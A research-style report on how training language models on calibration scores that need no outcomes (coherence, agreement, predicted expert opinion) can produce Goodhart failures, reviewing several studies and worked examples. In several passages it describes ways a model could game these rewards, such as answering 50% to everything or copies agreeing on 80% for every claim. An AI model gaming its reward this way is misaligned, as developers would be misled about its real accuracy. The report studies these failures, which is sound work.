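# Goodhart failures when AI is trained on calibration scores that need no outcomes

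## Credences on questions that never resolve, and the scores used in place of outcomes

Language models can put a probability on almost any claim. Some of those claims never resolve, meaning that no later event, record or measurement will show whether they were true. One example is the claim that fewer Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if the United States had ordered everyone to wear a mask from April. Nobody can run 2020 again with the order in place. Another is that pandemics will kill more than 500 million people over the next hundred years. Nobody who works on that question today is likely to be alive to check the answer. A third is that a liberal British politician of the early 1840s would have counted schooling among the "necessaries of life". Two historians could read every surviving speech and still disagree about this. The claim adapts a question from *Chronologic* (2026),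 which tests how well language models represent the past and treats historical texts as samples from a wider range of acceptable answers.

People want probabilities for such claims because decisions depend on them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on judgements about how history would have gone if someone had acted differently, reasoning that lessons for the future rest on such judgements. Since history runs only once, the agency tested its methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes inside complex simulations. Public policy has the same difficulty. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) observes that forecasting contests have stayed at the edge of policy debates, partly because nobody can objectively settle afterwards what a policy caused. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) argues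 that even modest gains in information about threats to humanity's survival would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. Those gains are slow to check. A 2022 tournament on such risks collected forecasts from 169 people, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

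Even when questions do resolve, the outcomes come late. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster open questions, waiting for them to resolve and then scoring the answers, but notes that this is impractical for anyone who needs a quick evaluation. Developers therefore use scores for a model's probabilities that they can compute without knowing whether the claims are true. This report calls such scores outcome-free proxies. They can be useful for evaluating a model, but training a model to maximise one is riskier, because the score may rise while the probabilities get no better, or get worse.

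### What a score with outcomes measures

A credence is the probability a model states for a claim. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the traditional betting interpretation, in which a credence is the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. At a credence of 0.7, 70 cents is fair to both buyer and seller. The scores discussed here apply to the stated number whether or not the model has a belief behind it, which is disputed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because nothing in that training makes truth the standard for its internal states. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can supply that standard.

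A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true. Calibration does not guarantee informativeness, the extent to which credences separate true claims from false ones. For example, if half of 1,000 claims are true, a model that gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which claims to act on.

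The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A credence of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it is false (0.7 squared). The model that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every claim, so its Brier score is 0.25.

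Now suppose a different model sorts the same 1,000 claims into two piles. It gives 90% to 500 of them, of which 450 are true, and 10% to the other 500, of which 50 are true. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.09. If it kept the same two piles but answered 100% and 0%, it would score 0.10. The arithmetic behind these figures has three parts:

- Start from 0.25, the score of a model that knows only that half the claims are true.
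- Subtract the informativeness, which here is the squared distance between each pile's share of true claims and one half: 0.4 squared, or 0.16.
- Add the miscalibration, the squared gap between the credence and the pile's share of true claims. That is zero for the answers of 90% and 10%, and 0.1 squared, or 0.01, for the answers of 100% and 0%.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its best estimate. If that estimate is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. This matters for training because a developer who uses a proper score with real outcomes rewards the model for stating its best estimate, which is what she wants. Without outcomes, she has nothing to compare the credence with and has to find some other quantity to reward.

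She also can't assume that good calibration on other questions will carry over. Calibration depends on both the model and the set of claims, as Matta and colleagues stress. If only the 500 false claims from the example are counted, the model that always answers 50% is wrong by 50 percentage points on average, even though its answers are the same. A model that is well calibrated on questions about next month's elections may be poorly calibrated on questions about the next century's pandemics.

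### Scores without outcomes

A developer can check without outcomes whether a model's credences are coherent, meaning that they could all come from one probability distribution. The simplest requirement is that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Philosophers use bets to explain what is wrong with breaking this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each for 51 cents apiece. She pays $1.02 and exactly one of the bets pays her $1, so she loses two cents whether or not the claim is true. If her credences were both 0.45, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 90 cents and collect the dollar.

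A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever turns out to be true. The Dutch book argument goes back to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey, and the term "coherent", as used here, comes from Bruno de Finetti. Incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent credences never allow one, at least for a finite number of bets. Looking for a Dutch book is therefore an exact test of coherence.

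The test also catches contradictions less obvious than one between a claim and its negation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) search by computer for the most profitable bets against a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability that a stock's return would land in a certain range, 38.33% that it would land in the neighbouring range, and 81.67% that it would land in either. Each number looks sensible alone, but a bettor who uses them as prices, buying a bet that pays $1 on each separate range and selling one on the combined range, gains 3.34 cents whatever the stock does.

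Coherent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, warns that coherence does not certify calibration.

Consistency scores, the first family of outcome-free proxies, measure coherence. The developer asks a model logically related questions separately and penalises answers that are inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

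Agreement scores compare answers to the same question. A developer can ask one model the question sixteen times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence. Or she can reward a model when its answer matches, or helps to predict, the answers of other models or copies of itself.

The last family of scores rewards credences that are close to predicted expert opinion, meaning what a chosen group of experts would probably say. The closest human precedent is Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring, in which a group of forecasters with strong track records tries to predict the median forecast of another such group.

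Scores used in place of outcomes reward consistency and agreement with experts because a model that knows a subject well tends to contradict itself less, give the same answer twice, and come close to the experts' answers. But a model that doesn't know the subject can do the same. It can avoid contradicting itself by answering 50% to every claim and every negation, several copies of it can share one misconception, and it can learn what experts usually say without any grasp of whether they are right.

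### Measuring with a score and training on it

A developer who uses a proxy only to measure a model does not change the model. *Latent Coherence* (2026), for example, proposes using the size of a model's inconsistencies to flag answers that deserve less trust. For that purpose, the proxy need only correlate with accuracy among the models and answers the developer is likely to encounter.

In training, the score changes the model, usually through reinforcement learning. For each of many questions, the model produces several answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the best-known version, which Hofweber and colleagues describe, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to imitate the ratings and supply the scores. A developer who uses an outcome-free proxy doesn't need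 human raters, so she can train the model cheaply on any question she can write down.

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its credences for a claim and its negation add up to 100%. The model tries four pairs: 70% and 40%, 80% and 50%, 60% and 40%, and 50% and 50%. Only the last two earn full marks, so training makes both more likely. If the claim is true, 60% was a better answer than 50%, but both pairs earn the same reward. A pair of 5% and 95% would have earned it too. The reward does nothing to prevent a model from learning to give uninformative answers, though whether training on it leads to such answers is an empirical question.

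Measuring and training are less distinct than these two cases suggest. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model on something else, then releases the one with the best consistency score, is also optimising for that score, though much more weakly than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning would. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the strength of the optimisation as central to how badly a proxy fails.

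Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. From here on, "Goodhart failure" covers both forms and means that the measure rises while the goal it stood for stalls or gets worse.

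Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure. The mildest, regressional, occurs because a proxy score reflects noise as well as the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a developer picks the most coherent of a hundred models, that model will probably stand out less in accuracy than in coherence. If skill and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a model that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in skill. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but a developer who knows roughly how noisy the score is can discount it accordingly.

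Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes the score into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that contradict themselves less may well know more. But the models with no contradictions include one that says 50% to everything, a type that was probably missing from the sample where the pattern was observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid this problem and that optimising too hard leads away from them.

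In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Broad knowledge may make a model both accurate and coherent, but a developer can make it coherent without making it more accurate by training it to answer every negation with 100% minus its first answer. This leaves the accuracy of the first answer unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a parallel from ordinary language-model training. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, training on a reward that favors length will produce longer answers that are no better.

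The adversarial variant needs a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Two copies of a model that earn reward whenever their credences match could exploit the reward in a similar way by assigning 80% to every claim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. It added that more capable systems might one day do so, and that its results might then no longer hold.

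## What a score computed without outcomes can show about calibration

Consistency scores have the best-developed theory of any outcome-free proxy. The theory starts from the Dutch book argument and shows fairly exactly what incoherence proves about calibration and what coherence does not prove.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A Dutch book against a model either exists or doesn't, so a developer who wants a score has to measure how incoherent the model is. One natural measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, formulates this as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

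The developer first lists the claims and every possible world, meaning every combination of truth values that logic allows. A claim and its negation have two possible worlds, since exactly one of them is true. The bettor then chooses a stake for each claim, positive to buy a bet that pays $1 per unit and negative to sell one, with the model's credences as the prices. Write pᵢ for the credence in claim i, bᵢ for the stake on it, and tᵢ for its truth value, which is 1 or 0 depending on the world. The score is the best worst-case profit:

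L(p) = max over stakes b of [ min over worlds of Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor could keep doubling the profit by doubling every stake, so every incoherent model would have an infinite score.

Suppose a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 70%. The bettor sells half a unit of each bet, collects 60 cents, and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. No other stakes guarantee more, so the score is 0.10. Kato notes that when total stakes are limited in this way, the guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any single credence. Here both credences have to drop by 10 points, to 40% and 60%.

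By de Finetti's theorem, the guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. It is easy to show that coherent credences allow no guaranteed profit. If the credences all come from one probability distribution over the possible worlds, every bet at the model's prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of these bets can make money in every world.

The proof of the other direction is geometric. Each possible world is represented by a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the claims. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these points, so they fill a convex shape, one without dents. Any incoherent set of credences is a point outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate it from the shape, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

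The running time of an exact test depends on the number of possible worlds, which, as Kato points out, can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Thirty claims can have more than a billion possible worlds.

Coherent credences can still be very inaccurate, so Andrews proposes using the score as a measurement and as an added penalty in training, but rules out using it as the only training objective.

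### Why incoherence gives only a lower bound

Andrews's program tests one set of credences, but calibration is a property of many sets. To connect the two, Kato considers a model that answers the same related questions about each of many inputs. For example, the model might give one probability that a news article is about sport and another that it isn't.

If the model's answers to both questions are calibrated, its average credence in "sport" equals the share of articles about sport, and its average credence in "not sport" equals the share of other articles. Those shares add up to 100%, so the averages must too. If the averages add up to 119% instead, the answers to at least one question are miscalibrated, and the two averages are off by at least 19 points in total, or an average of at least 9.5 points per question.

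Kato calls such a figure a certificate. It is a minimum for the model's calibration error, computed without outcomes, and it applies to the group of questions as a whole. The entire error might come from the answers on "sport" or from those on "not sport", and more credences of the same kind would never show which.

The true error can be far above the minimum, and some kinds of incoherence don't raise the minimum at all. The model in Kato's Counterexample 2 contradicts itself on every input, because its credences in a claim and its negation never add up to 100%, but it is calibrated on each question. On half of the inputs it gives the claim 0% and the negation 50%. On the other half it gives the claim 100% and the negation 50%. The claim is always true when it gets 100% and never true when it gets 0%, so the negation, which always gets 50%, is true half of the time. An auditor who reported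 the average distance from coherence as the degree of miscalibration would report 0.25 for this model, although its calibration error on each question is zero.

The contradiction matters to anyone who sees both answers together, because the 50% is then wrong every time. A stricter measure in Kato's paper compares credences with frequencies within each combination of answers, and on that measure the model's error is 0.25. An auditor must therefore decide which kind of calibration she means before saying how much error a contradiction proves. In a slightly larger example of Kato's, the average distance from coherence is 3/16, but the question-by-question error provable without outcomes is only 1/16.

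Counterexample 3 is more worrying for a developer who wants to train on coherence. A model gives a claim 30% and its negation 70% on half of the inputs, and 70% and 30% on the rest. A fair coin flip, independent of the model's answers, decides whether the claim is true. The model's credences are always coherent, but they are 20 percentage points away from the true probability of 50%. A model that is certain of a claim on every input, when the claim is never true, is as miscalibrated as possible, yet no bettor could guarantee a profit against it whether or not the claim is true.

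Without outcomes, no test can prove that coherent credences are miscalibrated. The credences would be perfectly calibrated if the true world on each input were drawn at random with the model's own probabilities, and an auditor who sees no outcomes can't rule that out. A certificate of zero therefore means only that calibration hasn't been refuted, and it doesn't show that the model is calibrated.

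Even a positive certificate gives little information about changes in the error. In one simulation, Kato kept a model's answers fixed and changed the truth. The model gave a claim and its negation equal credences, so it was usually incoherent. With unlimited data, the certificate would have stayed at 0.24 while the true error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45.

A mistake about logic can also make the certificate wrong. Kato describes a perfectly calibrated model that answers questions about two of three possible labels. An auditor who forgets the third label expects the two credences to add up to 100%, and so obtains a certificate of 0.20 when the model's true error is zero.

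### Certificates for four real predictors

Kato also ran a preregistered study to find out whether certificates come out positive on real systems. The four predictors were:

- Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over given options instead of text
- Eikos-4B, an open-weight model of the same type
- Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Eikos-4B is based
- a text classifier built on DeBERTa-v3-large

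They classified news articles into four topics (the AG News data set) and encyclopedia entries into fourteen categories (DBpedia-14). For each news article, a predictor answered one multiple-choice question about the topic and also answered, for every topic, whether the article belonged to it and whether it didn't. This gave twelve probabilities per news article, compared with 47 per entry on DBpedia-14.

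A betting program chose its bets on each item before seeing the answers for that item, and counted only the profit it would make in the possible world that was worst for it. If such a program keeps winning, the predictor can't be calibrated, and the size of the winnings gives a lower bound on its error.

All seven certificates in the main study were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato set the confidence levels so that the chance of any false alarm among the seven was at most 5%, assuming the items were independent draws from one source. Each certificate turned positive within 170 to 1,580 items. In a pilot of 200 items, the eighth combination, Jev on DBpedia-14, narrowly missed the threshold for continuing.

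Both data sets come with correct labels, so Kato could also estimate the actual errors:

| Predictor | Data set | Certificate | Error estimated with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | AG News | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| DeBERTa | DBpedia-14 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Eikos-4B | DBpedia-14 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| DeBERTa | AG News | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Eikos-4B | AG News | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | AG News | 0.185 | 0.217 |
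| Qwen3.5-4B | DBpedia-14 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

The certified minimum was between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error. Ranking the seven cases by this minimum gave nearly the right order, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. This is encouraging for measurement, but seven cases are few, and a case with a higher minimum doesn't necessarily have a higher error. Kato recommends using certificates to decide where to focus labelling effort, but not to replace labels.

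### Removing the incoherence and keeping the error

This study didn't reward the predictors for coherence. If it had, the two columns might not have matched so closely. A model's error consists of the part that a certificate detects and a remainder that it can't. A developer might train Qwen3.5-4B until its certificate on DBpedia-14 falls from 0.194 to zero. If the training corrects the wrong answers, the error might fall from about 0.215 to 0.02. But the training might instead turn incoherent errors into coherent ones that are as large or larger, and the certificate would still fall to zero.

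Kato gives an example where the error grows. A model assigns 60%, 60% and 10% to three claims, exactly one of which is true on each occasion. The claims are true 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The credences add up to 130%, so the smallest correction by squared distance takes 10 points off each, leaving 50%, 50% and 0%. The certificate falls from 0.1 to zero, but the average gap between credence and frequency rises from 16.7 to 20 points. The correction brought the second credence closer to the truth, but it also lowered the first, which was right, and the third, which was already too low.

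The average squared gap, however, falls from about 0.057 to 0.047 in the same example. The decrease follows from a general theorem.

### The case for correcting incoherent credences

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent replacement with a better total score in every possible world. The result holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. Any change to coherent credences makes the total worse in at least one world. The theorem is the strongest theoretical argument for using coherence to improve a model, because the improvement doesn't depend on which claims are true.

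Take the model that gives a claim 50% and its negation 70%. The nearest coherent pair is 40% and 60%, and the Brier penalties change as follows:

| | Claim | Negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, before | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Claim true, after | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Claim false, before | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Claim false, after | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The total Brier penalty falls by 0.02 either way, which is also the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.1² + 0.1². Geometrically, the penalty is the squared distance from the credences to the point that represents the true world. Every possible world is a point in the convex shape of coherent credences, and moving from outside a convex shape to its nearest point brings the credences closer to every point in it.

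The guarantee covers only the total penalty. If the claim is true, the penalty on the claim rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the total improves only because the penalty on the negation falls by slightly more. A developer who cares about the claim and asked about the negation only as a check may end up with a worse answer about the claim.

Kato shows that, without outcomes, any change to the credence in a single uncertain claim could raise the expected Brier penalty on that claim. The original 50% may have been exactly right, with the whole error in the credence given to the negation. In that case, changing the 50% to 40% raises the expected penalty on the claim from 0.25 to 0.26.

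Replacing all of a model's answers to a single question with their average guarantees that the calibration error on that question doesn't rise, and may remove it entirely. A model that gave 25% on half of the inputs and 75% on the other half would now give 50% on all of them. Few developers would want this, because the answers lose all of their informativeness. If the original answers in this example were calibrated, the Brier score would get worse by 0.0625.

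The theorem also guarantees an improvement only for certain coherent credences, and most coherent pairs don't qualify. For the model that gives a claim 50% and its negation 70%, a coherent pair lowers the total Brier penalty whether the claim is true or false only if it gives the claim between about 39.2% and 41.2%. A pair of 50% and 50% has a total penalty of 0.50 either way, which is better than the model's 0.74 if the claim is true but worse than its 0.34 if the claim is false. A reward for coherence alone is the same for every coherent pair. The guarantee of Predd and colleagues therefore applies to replacing the model's credences with the nearest coherent ones, but not to training that merely pushes the model towards coherence of any kind.

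### Correcting a model with a better-calibrated one

Credences can show which of two conflicting answers is wrong only when combined with an extra assumption. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reference model is calibrated and uses it to correct a stronger model that isn't. Such pairs are common among language models. The base model, which has learned only to predict text, is often less accurate but better calibrated than the version tuned to follow instructions.

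In one example, two models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The strong model gives 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. The other model, used as the reference, gives 50% every time and is calibrated, so half of the investments double. The strong model is 10 points too low on average, and the smallest correction under the Brier score raises its answers to 20% and 80%. This improves its Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two groups, as long as they average 50%. The reference gives no information about which investments are better, but it supplies the right overall level, and the strong model keeps its distinction between better and worse investments.

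Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if, given their paired answers, some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. The name is a little misleading, since mutually calibrated models can both be badly wrong. Their central theorem is that, if the reference model is calibrated, a correction guaranteed to improve the strong model exists exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

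If the reference in the example had always given 40%, it would have matched the strong model's average. The strong model might still have been useless, with 40% of the investments doubling in both groups, or it might have been exactly right, in which case any change would have made it worse. The method relies on disagreement between the two models, so it can do nothing about an error that leaves them compatible.

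The correction can also do harm if the reference is wrong. Suppose only 40% of the investments double, so the 50% reference is 10 points too high. The correction then makes the strong model's Brier score worse by 0.01. In this example, it stops helping once the reference is more than five points too high. Kong and colleagues prove that, in general, the improvement is at least a gain from resolving the disagreement minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the reference's calibration error.

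They tested the method on three families of models with about 8 billion parameters, using each base model as the reference for its instruction-tuned version. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the error fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3 and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral 3, with almost no change in accuracy. For LLaMA 3.1 it fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, while a standard correction fitted with labels reduced it to 0.036.

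The result for LLaMA was weaker even though its base model was the best calibrated of the three on this test. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the large share of that model's answers with low confidence, which gave the method less information to use. A dummy reference that always spread its probability evenly over the options also produced much smaller improvements. So in practice, a good reference has to be informative as well as calibrated.

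All of these tests had answer keys, which made it possible to confirm that the base models were better calibrated. Kong and colleagues recommend their method only where prior knowledge or a small labelled sample supports the choice of reference. A developer can't take that sample from claims that never resolve. She would have to check the reference on questions that do resolve, then argue that its calibration also holds for claims that don't, such as those about the next century's pandemics.

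## Consistency checks as a measure of forecasting skill, and forecasts adjusted to pass them

If better forecasters contradict themselves less, a developer can use consistency to judge which of two models forecasts better as soon as they answer, even on questions about 2050. Researchers can test this method on questions that have since resolved.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran the first such checks on the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked the models, for example, how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2028, 2032 and 2036, a number that can't go down. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%, were off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. None of the questions had resolved, so the study couldn't compare consistency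 with accuracy.

### From a question to a consistency score

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy the next year. They started with 242 yes-or-no questions with deadlines from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then combined these base questions into logically related sets. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the format with a set that has a later deadline and asks whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. A language model also rated how relevant the questions in a set were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's valuation and Sri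 Lanka's rice harvest. It also rejected sets with faulty logic.

The model under test answers each question in a separate query, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. A program then scores the set by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Andrews's version of this score limits the bettor's stakes. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades, which also keeps the profit finite. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. For a claim with credence p and its negation with credence q, the largest guaranteed profit is:

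V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

With credences of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The bettor moves the prices to roughly 45% and 55% and earns about one cent whether or not the claim is true. Paleka and colleagues count any set that scores 0.01 or more as a failure.

The logarithms increase the penalty near certainty. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057. The earlier study by Fluri and colleagues treated the two cases as equally bad. Paleka and colleagues computed a second score that adjusts for noise. It divides the size of each contradiction by the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world a limited number of times.

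### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

The tested forecasters used eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview. Some models were tested both with and without instructions to reason before answering. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, and their forecasts were often inconsistent. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from forecasting platforms' questions.

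The table lists the ten checks, where P(A) is the credence in claim A. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the average guaranteed profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the credences must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
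| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
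| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, Cond, has the highest correlation, 0.92 on platform questions. The best aggregate, the noise-adjusted score over all ten checks, reaches 0.85 on platform questions and 0.66 on news questions.

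The correlations are weaker on the news questions, and some are negative. The correlation for the negation check is −0.36, so forecasters who did worse on it tended to be slightly more accurate. But the platform correlations are based on only fourteen forecasters and the news correlations on twelve. With so few, a correlation between roughly −0.55 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance, so the negative correlations and many of the positive ones are weak evidence. Only the two checks on conditional probabilities have correlations above this range on both sets of questions.

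Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They did this because weak models that are both inaccurate and inconsistent would have made the correlation look stronger. This also excluded any forecaster that was consistent but worse than chance.

Part of the correlation comes from general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The aggregate consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores, though only slightly more by the guaranteed-profit measure. These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of a single model's answers to trust. The relationship is also only statistical, and Kato notes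 that none of these earlier measures of incoherence gives a bound on calibration error in general.

Encouraged by the correlations, Paleka and colleagues released a benchmark of 3,000 sets, built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning before it answered, failed the negation check on 49% of the sets and the conditional check on 66%. The questions have no answers yet, so a model that sees them in training can't memorise the results. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare a model before and after training on resolved questions.

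### Newer models and irrelevant details

By late 2026 the models in that study were two years old. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025, a model saw the previous 60 daily returns without the company's name, then gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the model answered a separate query about each. Across all variants, they collected 365,100 answers.

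Andrews and Sarkar scored the answers with Andrews's measure, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Unlike the ten checks, which each test one kind of relation, this measure catches any contradiction among the 14 answers. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days, far more than rounding could produce.

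Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly, since 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed significantly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. This is good evidence in favour of consistency scores for a developer who wants a quick comparison.

The correlation comes from a narrow domain, however. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, so accuracy here probably depends mostly on knowing how often returns land in each range. A model that misreads a question or miscalculates will lose points on both measures, and the correlation may reflect these errors more than any knowledge of the stocks. The training data for some of the models may also have included the actual returns, which would distort their accuracy scores.

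Andrews and Sarkar then added to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt a short note from the person asking, which should have made no difference to the forecast. In one note she said she had drunk coffee that morning, and in another that her phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten. In two of the most damaging, she said that she felt optimistic about the stock, or that she knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. With the standard prompt, 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence.

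Useful information could also increase incoherence. Guaranteed profits rose when the prompt named the company, and rose further when the prompt also included a news headline about the company. A developer who chose prompts by their consistency scores would leave out the headline, even if it made the forecasts more accurate.

When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple consistency measures when they assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event, such as a Bitcoin price above $200,000 or above $220,000. A model that sees related questions together can make its numbers fit together without knowing more about the subject. Consistency is therefore a better measure of skill when the questions are asked separately, as in both of the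 larger studies.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents at each horizon. The measure can therefore be computed for distant questions, but nobody yet knows whether it still tracks accuracy at those horizons.

### Perfect scores without knowledge

All of these correlations describe models trained for other purposes. Looking at forecasters that know nothing helps show what else could earn a high score.

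The simplest gives 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues mention that it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and it also passes four others. It passes Consequence because 0.5 is no greater than 0.5, and AndOr because both sides add up to 1. It passes And because 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.5, and Or because it lies between 0.5 and 1. It fails the remaining three:

- But requires 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5, which is 1.
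- Cond requires 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.25, to equal 0.5.
- CondCond requires 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.125, to equal 0.5.

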